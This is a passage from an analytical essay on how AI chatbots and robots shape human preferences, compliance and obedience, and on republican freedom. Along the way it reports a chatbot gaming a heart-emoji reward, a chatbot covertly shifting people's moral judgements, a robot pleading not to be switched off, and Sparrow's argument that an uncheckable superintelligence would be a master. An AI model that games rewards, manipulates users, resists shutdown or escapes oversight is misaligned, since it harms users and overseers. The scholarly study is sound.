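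Meta has since trained a chatbot on feedback from real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emojis that people can attach to replies from Meta's AI assistant. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, but users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be active in the second week. The researchers trained a model to predict hearts and used its predictions as part of the chatbot's reward. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline. Its tone became more bubbly, and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell.

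Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and putting too much weight on hearts led the chatbot to add lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" This is gaming a measure rather than changing users' preferences. Han and colleagues counted reactions and did not examine whether users came to want different things from the chatbot.

A reward based on first impressions can also favour the qualities that create attachment. In the four-week British experiment on warm and cold companions, warm versions had their biggest advantage in the first session, which is when developers typically collect ratings for training. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was not far below the level that produced the most attachment in their experiment. Ratings that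 favour warmth would be expected to produce this trend, although developers may also have made their models warmer on purpose.

### From changed behaviour to changed preference

Franklin and Ashton (2022), in *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics*, argue that robots that learn people's preferences also form them. A social robot works out what its user likes by watching or asking and adapts its behaviour, and the user then behaves differently in response. They argue that robots are especially good at changing behaviour because they have bodies, and cite studies in which people followed instructions from a robot more readily than from a tablet and changed their answers to match those of a group of robots. Since people can come to prefer what they already do, they conclude that any change in behaviour caused by a robot produces new preferences.

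The evidence shows that behaviour can lead to new preferences, but the conclusion holds only if it always does. A pedestrian who steps onto the grass to let a delivery robot pass does not come to prefer walking on grass. The woman who went running because a chatbot had put it in her calendar still wanted the same things afterwards. According to the research reviewed in *Constructive Alignment*, making a choice changes preferences mostly when they were weak or uncertain.

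A robot that infers preferences from behaviour will record a new preference when a person's behaviour changes, even if their preferences haven't. Suppose a care robot brings an elderly man tea at four o'clock, and he drinks it because refusing seems rude. The robot will record that he likes tea at four. To find out whether he does, someone would have to take the robot away for a few weeks and see what he makes for himself.

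These objections still allow the weaker conclusion that robots can shape what people want when they don't yet have firm preferences, as with a child or someone who has just moved into a care home. Franklin and Ashton are also right that a robot rewarded for anticipating its user's wishes would earn more reward by making those wishes more predictable.

### Lasting change in people

The best direct test so far concerns whom people want to confide in. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, conducted with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or any topic they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and, separately, with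 a human.

| Topic of conversation | Would choose an AI (before, after) | Would choose a human (before, after) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6%, 43.2% | 82.6%, 72.3% |
| Any | 24.9%, 34.4% | 80.5%, 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2%, 19.0% | 83.1%, 81.6% |

The bottom row fits poorly with Franklin and Ashton's argument. These participants also started talking to an AI every day, but the habit did not make them more willing to confide in one.

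The trial has weaknesses. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained, mostly because the researchers excluded those who dropped out, missed tasks or barely used the chatbot. The final survey came at the end of the 28 days, so nobody knows how long the shift lasted. It also measured only what people said they would do, and some may still have phoned a friend when something went wrong.

Part of the shift may be ordinary learning. In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them a partner. After talking for five minutes, 70.1% of those paired with the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those paired with a person. Those who talked to the AI also came to see AI as more supportive than they had thought. If that belief was accurate,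 they changed their minds for a good reason, and their underlying wish for support may have stayed the same.

Learning is a less convincing explanation for the results of the four-week companion experiment, because people who discover that something is good usually enjoy it more. The warm versions left people's wish for future AI companionship 5.8 points higher than the cold ones did, even as their appeal faded. In a parallel experiment with 1,506 people, a single conversation had no such effect a month later, so repetition seems to matter, as it did for Priya. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk and colleagues raise the possibility of a self-reinforcing cycle, in which the AI people use now affects the AI they want later. That would be worse than Priya's case, since she at least enjoys the gossip.

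People may enjoy human company less when they compare it with sycophantic AI. The title of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) states the main result of a three-week experiment. People affected this way might turn to AI more often without liking it any more than before.

Some evidence suggests that chatbots can also change moral values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. A chatbot then secretly tried to persuade them to judge an act more leniently if they had rated it above the middle of the nine-point scale, and more strictly if they had rated it below. Average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1 when the chatbot argued for leniency and rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when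 it argued for strictness. Both shifts were slightly larger two weeks later.

These results need a larger replication. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time, even without a chatbot. This could explain the shift, because the chatbot always argued towards the middle. Ratings of the comparison scenarios, which people discussed without moral persuasion, did not shift on average, but their average was already near the middle, where upward and downward drift would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report extra analyses that rule out this explanation, but only 47 people returned for the follow-up. Judging one manager less harshly is also a smaller change than caring less about fairness.

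### Which preferences should count?

If a system does change what someone wants, its designers need a standard for judging the result. Carroll and colleagues show that using the person's initial preferences can still give the system a reason to change them, although this standard seems to remove any such reason. In their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition turns him into a poet, and he then hates the life and wants to stop. The assistant keeps him writing because his original self would have approved.

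Sticking to people's initial preferences can also trap them. A therapy chatbot that served a patient's wishes as they were on the first day might reinforce habits of thought he would otherwise have outgrown. In the simulations in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), tying an AI more closely to people's past preferences made them worse off overall. The paper draws on the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who proposes giving weight to a person's past, present and future selves. This is more balanced, but someone has to set the weights, and a system could still influence which future self is counted.

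Judging a system by a person's final preferences has the advantage of hindsight, but it rewards the system for making that person easy to please. In another of Carroll and colleagues' cases, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for fast food. The assistant finds that soothing her worries satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables. She ends up eating badly but truly content, so the assistant has done well by her final preferences.

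Counting preferences at each moment takes account of what people want while they are living with the result, but it lets a long period of manufactured enthusiasm outweigh a short period of unhappiness, as happened with Priya. Carroll and colleagues give a harsher example, in which a system shows Bob conspiracy theories. He would hate to become a conspiracy theorist, so the first exposure scores −100. But that exposure also converts him, so every later one scores +100.

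Approval on reflection is a test of whether people would endorse the change after thinking it over. *Constructive Alignment* turns this into a limit on how much a person may regret the whole course of events, judged by the preferences they have at the end. But the system has already shaped those preferences, so Bob might reflect at length and still thank it. The paper therefore adds other limits, including one against manipulation, which brings back the dispute over what manipulation is. One could instead ask what Bob would want if he were fully informed and thinking clearly. But designers would have to guess his answers, and they may substitute their own.

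Carroll and colleagues also consider a cautious standard that allows a system to act only if the person would rate the outcome at least as highly as inaction under every set of preferences they might come to have. This protects Bob, but it also rules out a lot of help. For example, Diana is lying on the sofa, tired and scrolling through her phone, and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. If it did, she would feel energetic and be glad, and would want it to do the same the next time she was tired. Under the cautious standard, the trainer still could not nudge her, because she objects to it while she is tired.

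Bob's and Diana's cases are identical in the model, including the numbers. Most people would still object to converting Bob but would at least be tempted to nudge Diana. If they are right, a formula based only on preferences and rewards cannot be the correct standard, because it would have to give the same answer in both cases.

The missing information is how the change happens. Diana's comes from exercise, which she can judge for herself and stop at any time, whereas Bob's probably depends on false claims. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations with chatbots for signs that they disempower users, makes a similar distinction. It does not count a change as distortion if the AI helped someone articulate values they already held, or corrected a factual mistake behind a moral view. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) likewise separates legitimate changes, such as those that result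 from deliberation, from changes that an AI might ignore.

Asking permission would help in many cases. Alice gave clear instructions in advance, and Diana could do the same on a day when she has energy. Priya's app could have asked whether she wanted to try something new. But people who give permission in advance may not know what they are agreeing to. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change people's values in ways they cannot foresee.

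### Sour grapes

People also change what they want when no one is pushing them. In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to introduce adaptive preferences, which adjust to what a person can get. The fox changes its belief about the grapes, but Elster was mainly interested in cases where the desire itself changes. He thought satisfying such a preference counts for little, because the fox would want the grapes if it could reach them. He distinguished this unconscious adjustment from deliberately learning to be content with what one has.

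Some adaptation is sensible. A singer who loses her voice can come to love teaching without deceiving herself. The philosopher Donald Bruckner, whose defence of adaptive preferences Carroll and colleagues cite, argues that many such preferences are rational, and that one can identify the good ones by whether the person endorses them on appropriate reflection. This test works better for the singer than for Bob, because no one caused her to lose her voice in order to profit from her new preference.

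Adaptive preferences make satisfaction a poor guide to whether an AI system is serving people well. Someone with no one to confide in might start talking to a chatbot and say a year later that he never much liked confiding in people anyway. He may have learned something about himself, or he may have stopped wanting what he could not have. Shi and colleagues note that people who use AI for emotional support often lack access to human support. Their participants' preference for humans fell, but this is not clearly an adaptation to lacking human support, because the trial did not take away anyone's friends. A better test would give isolated users regular, friendly human company for a few months and then ask them again whether they prefer people or AI.

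A company can also change what users want without persuading them, by taking an option away. If Priya's app had stopped offering astronomy, she might have decided after a while that she was never that interested in it, and her satisfaction scores would then have recovered.

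## Compliance and obedience

People also do things they don't want to do because someone tells them to. Suppose a man exercising with a rehabilitation robot after a knee operation wants to stop after twenty leg raises. The robot tells him to do ten more, and he does. The robot has got him to continue without changing what he wants, and perhaps without changing what he believes.

### Requests, advice and orders

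The man may have carried on with the leg raises because the robot asked nicely and refusing felt rude, because he trusted its advice about how much exercise his knee needed, or because it was in charge of the session. He complied in each case, since compliance means doing what one is asked, for whatever reason. He was obeying only if he did it because of the robot's position.

Changing the situation might reveal why the patient does the leg raises, which counting them would not. If he learned that the robot had confused his records with another patient's, he would no longer have grounds to trust its advice, but an obedient patient might still carry on. If a robot whose only job was to bring towels asked for ten more leg raises, an obedient patient would probably ignore it, while a polite one might do a few.

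Researchers have used the word "compliance" for different behaviours. Some counted people who changed an answer after a robot's suggestion, some measured how big a favour people would do for a robot, and others counted people who kept working after they had tried to stop. Some of the contradictions in this research may come from comparing studies of advice with studies of orders.

People can also comply without changing their opinion. *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026) distinguishes compliance from conversion, a change of belief, in an experiment where 127 people interacted with groups of AI agents. For example, if five chatbots in an online meeting all favour one job candidate, a manager may agree just to end the discussion, then follow her own opinion the next time she chooses alone.

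### From electric shocks to renaming files

Much of the research on obedience to robots copies the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s. Milgram's participants thought they were helping with a study of learning. An experimenter told them to give a man an electric shock for each mistake he made, raising the voltage each time, and urged them on when they hesitated. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In one version, according to the British Psychological Society, 26 of 40 participants went to the highest level, two steps beyond the button marked "Danger: severe shock".

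Researchers at the University of Manitoba replaced the shocks with the tedious task of changing the extensions of picture files from .jpg to .png by hand, supposedly to produce data for a machine-learning system. The batches grew from 10 files to 5,000. The researchers told participants three times that they could leave whenever they liked, but anyone who tried to stop heard up to four prods, beginning with "Please continue. We need more data" and ending with "The experiment requires that you continue". Those who still refused could go, and everyone else stayed for 80 minutes.

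*Can robots be managers, too?* (World Economic Forum, 2014), by James Young and Derek Cormier, describes an experiment they helped run in which the experimenter was either a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat or Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice. They had expected people to ignore the robot, but 46% obeyed it to the end, and 86% obeyed the human. People argued with the robot and proposed compromises, and many then went back to work.

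Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, extended the comparison to machines that look nothing like a person, including a disc-shaped robot and a computer server with lights. They found that obedience was not affected by the machine's body or by whether it seemed to act on its own, and suggested that it depends more on how much authority people think the machine has. Their explanation is plausible, but an earlier report on these machines covered only 32 people, and an experiment of that size can easily miss a real effect.

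Psychologists at SWPS University in Poland have since tried both kinds of task. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023), either a professor or a robot ordered people to give shocks. *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025) repeated the file-renaming experiment.

| Experiment | Task | Obeyed a human to the end | Obeyed a machine to the end |
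|---|---|---|---|
| Geiskkovitch and colleagues | Renaming files | 86% | 46% (humanoid), 38% (disc-shaped robot), 50% (server) |
| Grzyb and colleagues | Giving shocks | 90% | 90% |
| Maj and colleagues | Renaming files | 75% | 63% |

The identical figures for the shocks are weak evidence that people obey a robot as readily as a professor. Two people refused in each group of 20, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten or fifteen percentage points. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* explains that ethical rules also limited the researchers to ten buttons and 150 volts, whereas Milgram's machine went up to 450. All four refusals came at the seventh button or later, so the results for the professor and the robot might have differed if the scale had continued. Even so, 18 of the 20 people instructed by the robot were apparently willing to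 hurt a stranger, unless some of them guessed that the shocks were fake.

In the 2025 file-renaming experiment, many people stayed with the robot but did less work. According to SWPS University, they renamed 224 files on average, compared with 355 under a human. The average time per file was 82 seconds with the robot and 23 with the human. A few people who barely worked probably inflated the 82-second average, since renaming 224 files at that rate would take more than five hours.

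Haring and colleagues found a much wider gap when they asked military cadets to look for targets in blurry radar images. The cadets, who were used to taking orders, kept going for about 28 minutes when a human coach urged them on, but for only 8 to 11 minutes when a robot did.

### When authority backfires

Putting a robot in charge can make it less influential. In *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, Saunderson and Nejat (2021) had the humanoid robot Pepper suggest answers to memory and attention tasks, such as remembering a list of directions and working out where they led on a grid. Pepper played the researcher running the experiment for some of the 32 participants, and a helper to Saunderson, who played the researcher, for the rest. People changed their answers to match Pepper's suggestions more when it was a helper. They were also more open to its suggestions when it gave money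 for correct answers than when it took money away for wrong ones.

These results concern advice, so they do not contradict the Manitoba experiment. A robot in charge might be bad at convincing people that they have misremembered a list but still be good at keeping them working. Pepper's role was also not the only difference between the two versions. In a recording quoted in Scientific American's *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick*, the human experimenter asks Pepper what it thinks. This may have signalled that Pepper's opinion was worth hearing, and no one gave that signal when Pepper ran the experiment alone.

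The aversion to an authoritative robot seemed stronger among men, who may have felt that it threatened their status or independence, according to the University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures*. But dividing 32 people by both role and sex leaves only about eight in each group, so this finding is tentative.

Hou, Lee and Jung (2023), in *Should I Follow the Human, or Follow the Robot?*, gave each participant a human partner and a robot partner and varied which of them had power. Unlike Saunderson and Nejat, they found that whichever partner was in charge had more influence on the participant's decisions. But they compared a powerful robot with a less powerful human, while Saunderson and Nejat compared a robot in charge with the same robot as a helper. People may side with the adviser in charge partly because they have to choose between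 two who disagree.

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't People Follow Robot Leaders?*, try to explain such conflicting results by whether people accept a robot's power as legitimate. They ran three experiments with 431 people, who made decisions online with a simulated robot partner. Two of the experiments varied whether the leader had earned the position through competence or a fair procedure. People complied more when the robot's power was legitimate. In the third, participants saw a robot leader as less legitimate than a human one, and this accounted statistically for their lower compliance with the robot.

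The first two experiments are better evidence about cause, because the researchers controlled the reasons for the robot's power. In the third, people may have called the robot illegitimate because they disliked following it. Still, legitimacy would help explain the earlier findings. Nao had a university's backing and a plausible job collecting data, whereas the people who met Pepper as a researcher may have wondered why a robot was running an experiment.

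People may comply more with a short robot than a tall one, although height tends to help humans command respect. In *A Matter of Height*, Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025) tested a wheeled service table with 44 students. Each student finished a short task, was told that the experiment was over and waited for course credit. The table then rolled in carrying a tablet that invited them to answer 300 more questions. Students answered an average of 133 questions when the table was 95 centimetres high and 81 when it was 132 centimetres high.

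This is compliance with a request, because the researchers had said the experiment was over and the table gave no orders. Students reported less discomfort with the short table, but did not find it warmer or more competent. About the same number of students in each group picked up the tablet, so the table's height seems to have affected how long students continued rather than whether they started. The result needs repeating because it only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05).

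### Why people do what a robot tells them

Participants in the Manitoba experiment may have been obeying the university rather than the robot. They had come to take part in research, and the "we" in "We need more data" meant the researchers. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* quotes the researchers' suggestion that people may see a human, rather than the robot, as being in charge. This would explain why a server was obeyed about as often as a humanoid robot. But the human experimenter spoke for the same university and kept nearly twice as many people working as the robot did, so some of the authority must depend on who gives the order.

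Obedience to researchers is hard to distinguish from a wish to please them. A volunteer who believes that scientists need more data may keep renaming files to be helpful, without feeling that anyone has the right to demand it. Vice reports that 76% of participants considered the robot a legitimate authority, although they struggled to say why. This suggests that they continued because of perceived authority rather than helpfulness, but they may have called the robot legitimate to justify having obeyed it for an hour.

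Overtrust, or relying on a machine more than its abilities justify, may explain why people in other experiments followed a robot down a wrong turn during an evacuation and poured orange juice over a plant when a robot told them to. They may have assumed that the robot knew something they did not. Overtrust explains less well why some of the Manitoba participants carried on despite suspecting that Nao was broken, since they complied without much trust. *What If It Is Wrong*, by Karli, Cao and Huang, describes a similar case, in which a participant cooking under a robot supervisor doubted an ingredient, checked the recipe and still put the wrong one in the pot.

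Social presence, the sense of being with someone, may also explain compliance. People are more likely to carry out an odd request, such as throwing a book in the bin, when the robot is in the room than when it appears on a screen. *When Do Employees Follow AI Leaders?* (Juenke, Petri and colleagues, 2025) proposes that social presence and legitimacy both help to explain compliance with AI managers. The results for the server and the service table indicate that presence does not require a human shape. It does not require a body either. In an experiment by Schneeberger and colleagues, about 45% of people completed all eighteen increasingly embarrassing tasks, which included galloping like a horse, whether their instructor was an animated character or a human on a video call.

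Politeness may make it hard to refuse someone who seems present. A participant in Milgram's experiment did not want to hurt the man receiving the shocks, but stopping meant letting down the experimenter. Some of the Manitoba participants looked nervous or guilty when the robot ended the session. But participants also complained to the robot more crudely than to the human, and sometimes swore at it, which people trying to be polite seldom do.

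Sympathy can also produce compliance, even without authority. *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots* (Popular Science) describes an experiment in which a Nao robot worked through some tasks with 43 people and then begged them not to switch it off. Thirteen left it on, and the others took about twice as long to switch it off as people whose robot had said nothing. People also seem to care about relationships between robots. *I Know That Other Robot, You Can Turn Them Off* (Wright, Dang and Sebo, 2025) found that people were less likely to comply with a robot's instruction to undermine another robot when the two robots belonged to the same group. This suggests that compliance doesn't depend on authority alone.

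People's resistance to being pushed works against all of these. *Power in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hou, Cheon and Jung, 2024) notes that a controlling, aggressive manner often fails to give a robot real influence, and that people in one experiment trusted a dominant robot less. Resistance would explain why Pepper did better as a helper and perhaps why the tall table got fewer answers. People who worked slowly under the Polish robot may have been quietly resisting, or may simply have thought that a robot would not notice.

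Perceived authority, much of which comes from an institution, best explains why people carry on with a task after trying to stop. Sympathy and comfort better explain why they do favours. To find out how much of the authority comes from the institution, a researcher could return halfway through the renaming task and say that there is enough data, while the robot insists that people continue. People who had been obeying the university or trying to help the researcher would leave, so those who stayed would be doing so because of the robot. We would still learn little about workers managed by software that controls their pay, because the participants in these experiments had little to lose by refusing.

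### Informed consent to a social robot

If people comply too readily with robots, one solution is to tell them how robots influence them and let them decide whether to use one. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran et al., 2025) argues that this may not work. A robot that keeps its eyes on a user appears to be paying attention when it is only tracking a face. People respond to such signals partly by instinct. Infants follow a robot's gaze, and adults attribute feelings to simple shapes moving on a screen. The response does not depend on believing that the robot is alive, much as film audiences grow attached to characters they know are invented. Correcting that belief may therefore not stop the response.

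To consent, a person must hear the facts and be able to use them to make a decision. Berzuk and colleagues conclude that some users may be unable to make a meaningful choice about a social robot, however well informed they are.

People can know that a feeling is misplaced and still have it, but the feeling need not control what they do. For example, people cry at films but don't call an ambulance for the hero. Information about a specific tactic can also help people resist it. When Smith and colleagues labelled a chatbot's manipulative phrases, people's beliefs moved much less than they did without the labels.

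The Manitoba experiment is stronger evidence for Berzuk and colleagues' view. The participants knew they could leave, and many said so while arguing with the robot, yet they continued. However, the human experimenter kept even more people at work. People's failure to act on what they know is therefore a problem for consent in general. Doctors and researchers still ask for consent despite this problem, but they have added protections, such as the right to withdraw at any time.

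People who use robots need similar protections at the moment a robot pressures them. The man with the bad knee might agree to a robot trainer on Monday, fully informed, and still find it hard to stop on Wednesday when it asks for ten more leg raises. A button that ended the session without an argument would help him more than another page of explanation. So would a rule that the robot must accept his first refusal, unless he has asked it to push him. A physiotherapist could also ask him, with the robot out of the room, whether he wants to keep using it.

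Users still need information about things that instinct does not reveal. For example, a robot can close its eyes and keep recording through cameras elsewhere on its body. A user who knows this can leave the room or cover the cameras.

Children and people with dementia need more protection because they may not understand the explanation or use the button. Berzuk and colleagues discuss a trial in which an autistic boy made more eye contact with a Nao robot than with his teacher. The trial's researchers warned that a child might become permanently attached to a robot and prefer it to people. Both the benefit and the risk came from the boy's response to the robot's social behaviour, so his parents could not accept one and refuse the other. They could limit the sessions and watch whether he was also making more eye contact with people.

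### Asking a chatbot what to do

When a bored participant pointed out that he was free to leave, Nao could only repeat its prods, whereas a robot running on a language model could answer him. Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026), in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, argue that experiments with scripted or remote-controlled robots are poorly suited to studying such systems. Researchers can control the information a language model has about itself, the user and the situation, but not exactly what it says. It might produce a better argument for staying, which would increase compliance, or it might agree that the participant should go home.

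Chatbots already have this flexibility, but they seldom give orders, because users usually start by asking them for something. The best evidence on what happens next comes from Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?*, which used automated analysis to search 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, for patterns of disempowerment. These were conversations that could distort people's beliefs about reality, lead them to value judgements that were not really their own, or lead them to act against their values.

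| What the conversation might distort | Rate of severe cases |
|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | About 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgements | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | About 1 in 6,000 |

Milder cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. The researchers also looked for circumstances that make disempowerment more likely, such as treating Claude as a definitive authority. This happened in a severe form in about 1 in 3,900 conversations. Some of these users called Claude "Master" or "Daddy". A few may have been joking or playing a role, but someone who defers to a chatbot on most decisions has given it a great deal of power.

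Other users had Claude write entire messages to partners or relatives and apparently sent them word for word. Some regretted it, and one wrote, "I should have listened to my intuition." Users generally asked for this help with questions such as "what should I do?" and rarely objected to the answers. They handed over their judgement and Claude accepted it, without pressing them as Milgram's experimenter pressed his participants.

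Whether any of this is obedience depends on why the users did it. Suppose a woman wants to apologise to her sister but can't find the words. If she sends Claude's draft because it expresses what she means, she is delegating. If she sends it because she thinks Claude understands families better than she does, she is trusting advice. She is obeying only if she would rather not send the message but does so because Claude told her to. The text of a conversation often fits all three descriptions.

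The rates are low, but chatbots have many users. If a service handled 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 3,900 would mean more than 25,000 conversations a day in which someone treated the chatbot as a definitive authority. Some of these would involve the same person, since the study counted conversations rather than users, and someone devoted to a chatbot probably talks to it often.

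The figures also cover only one company's consumer product, and an AI system classified the conversations. They mostly measure the potential for harm, because the researchers could not see what people did after closing the chat. Conversations with disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the data cannot show whether the models changed, the users changed, or people began trusting chatbots with more personal questions.

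Users rated conversations with disempowerment potential more favourably than average. Training a model on those ratings could therefore encourage it to take over people's decisions. The ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's words or adopted its value judgements and regretted it.

### Can a machine have charisma?

Treating a chatbot as a master resembles what the sociologist Max Weber called charismatic authority. People obey a charismatic leader out of devotion to that person's exceptional qualities, rather than because of an office, a law or a tradition. *The Social Robot as 'Charismatic Leader'* (Gladden, 2014) predicted that robots would come to hold this kind of authority. Some would inspire people by their moral superiority, like fictional robots that sacrifice themselves for their human colleagues. Others would attract followers through superhuman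 knowledge or romantic allure.

Gladden provides a way to test this prediction. A robot has charismatic authority only if people obey it for its own sake. People obey an automated voice telling them to step back from a train's doors, but the authority belongs to whoever runs the railway. Nao does not clearly pass this test, because it spoke for a university. A robot guard tested by Agrawal and Williams does not clearly pass it either. About 60% of people complied with the guard's instructions at a building's exit. No one had told them whether it had any authority, but a guard at a door suggests that someone put it there.

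In *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots*, Chang, Rea and colleagues aim for a robot that people respect for its apparent capabilities, without attributing its authority to a person or an organisation. If the design succeeded, people should obey the robot about as readily in a public park as in a laboratory.

Claude's most deferential users fit Gladden's prediction better, because no institution tells them to obey it. But most people who rely on a chatbot probably do so because it is often right, as they would rely on a good accountant. Gladden calls this expert power and distinguishes it from charisma, in which a machine's knowledge is "intoxicating" rather than useful. One could tell the two apart by showing users a serious mistake the chatbot had made. Someone who relied on it as an expert would start checking its answers, while a devoted follower would make excuses for it.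 Devotion might also depend more on the follower than on the machine, if Erich Fromm was right that some people find pleasure in submission.

The evidence that romantic charisma leads people to obey an AI is weaker. People grow attached to companion apps, but that doesn't mean they do what the apps tell them. In the farewell experiment, most people left within about a minute even when their companions pleaded with them or ordered them to stay. However, these people had only just met their companions. A better test would be whether people who talk to a companion every evening would miss something important, such as a grandchild's birthday, because it told them to.

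Gladden also argues that people will never decide to follow a machine, but will discover afterwards that many small actions have led them to obey it. His example is email, which came to fill people's evenings without anyone choosing that. But a habit of checking email is obedience only if someone is giving orders, and that is usually an employer. Gladden uses "obedience" very broadly, even for buying a product because a favourite celebrity endorses it, which makes his prediction easier to fulfil.

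The idea of gradual submission is more convincing for chatbots. A woman might ask one for a recipe, then for help with a difficult email, and a year later ask whether to leave her husband, without ever deciding to make it an authority in her life. Studies that count separate conversations cannot detect this. Researchers would have to follow the same people for a year or more and record what they do when the chatbot's advice conflicts with their own judgement. If those people increasingly followed advice they still thought was wrong, that would be good evidence for Gladden's claim.

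## Domination as unchecked power

Republican political philosophers, named after the ancient Roman republic rather than any modern party, think that having unchecked power to interfere in someone's choices is enough to dominate them, even if that power is never used. Suppose a chatbot has given a woman only honest advice for years. The company that runs it may still dominate her if it could start misleading her tomorrow without being stopped or punished.

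### The kindly slaveholder

A slaveholder may be legally allowed to whip the people he owns whenever he likes, but be good-natured and leave them alone. On the view of freedom associated with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, people are free to the extent that no one interferes with them, so these slaves are fairly free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* points out that, on this view, they are also freer than a cruel man's slaves, and a slave becomes freer by learning to read his owner's moods and stay on his good side. Republicans find this absurd, because the slaves do as they wish only because their owner lets them, and he could change his mind at any time.

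Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) adds that there must be no doorkeeper with the power to close any of them. Philip Pettit has done more than anyone else to develop the modern version of this republican theory of freedom. The theory implies that a slaveholder would not free his slaves by becoming kinder. They become freer only as he loses power over them or they come to depend on him less.

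Republicans disagree about what counts as a check on power. Suppose Andrea gives Bob the keys to her drinks cupboard and tells him not to return them without a day's notice, however much she begs. Bob can stop her drinking tonight, but he does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions. Pettit concludes that people must share control of any power over them. Frank Lovett, another leading republican, has argued that publicly known and reliably enforced rules can be a sufficient check, even if the people subject to them had no say. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), he once accepted that if officials had kept strictly to explicit rules, apartheid might have stopped being domination, though it would still have been oppressive.

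In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) asks that people be secure enough in the choices that matter most, such as where to live and what to say, to look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He calls this the eyeball test, and it doesn't require complete protection. Where the law doesn't provide this security, social norms and the prospect of ostracism can provide some of it.

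### Removing, replacing and misrepresenting options

Pettit recognises three ways of interfering with a choice, and also counts a credible threat of any of them as interference. The table applies them to the encyclopedia's example of a cyclist and to a woman who looks for work through an AI assistant.

| Interference | The cyclist | The job seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Removing an option | Someone destroys her bicycle. | The assistant hides a vacancy from her. |
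| Replacing an option with a worse one | Someone slashes a tyre, so she can ride only after a repair. | The assistant ranks her lower with every employer if she applies to its owner's rivals. |
| Misrepresenting an option | Someone convinces her that only idiots ride bicycles. | The assistant tells her she has no chance of a job she could easily get. |

Pettit classes manipulation as misrepresentation because it distorts how someone perceives or understands an option. This fits the shop's chatbot that made a father afraid to buy his daughter a cheap laptop. Other manipulation fits less well. The mother who made her son feel guilty about going skiing attached a penalty to the trip without misrepresenting it, which is closer to replacing an option. The fundraiser who used a man's promise to his dying brother is harder to place, since the promise was real.

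Honest persuasion is not interference, and neither is an offer that people can decline, since it only gives them another option. A chatbot that persuades people with accurate evidence therefore doesn't interfere with them, however many it persuades. But domination depends on what someone could do, and the conspiracy experiments showed that a short instruction can be enough to make a model invent evidence. Whoever writes the instructions has the power to misrepresent the facts. Whether they dominate anyone depends on what consequences they would face for using that power.

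### Why a friendly superintelligence would be a master

Many researchers who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people in almost every field, hope to make it care about human welfare. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people would be slaves even if this succeeded. He starts from a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that, if we are lucky, such machines "might decide to keep us as pets". A pet with a kind owner still has an owner. Sparrow's argument has three premises:

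1. People should want to be free.
2. Being free means having no master, so people should not want a master.
3. A friendly superintelligence would be a master, because it could interfere in people's choices and they could not stop it.

It follows that people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Few would deny that freedom is worth wanting, and Pettit thinks that justice and democracy depend on it. The republican definition of freedom is having no master, and the example of the kindly slaveholder supports this definition. Sparrow spends most of the paper arguing that even a friendly superintelligence would be a master.

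Sparrow argues that a machine that interfered only for people's own good would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one. People would be unfree even if it also asked them what they wanted and carried out their decisions, because power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". A government must listen to its citizens, and they must be able to overthrow it if it fails to convince them. No one could overthrow a superintelligence clever enough to defeat every attempt. People would have reason to flatter it, as dogs please their owners to be fed, so they would fail the eyeball test.

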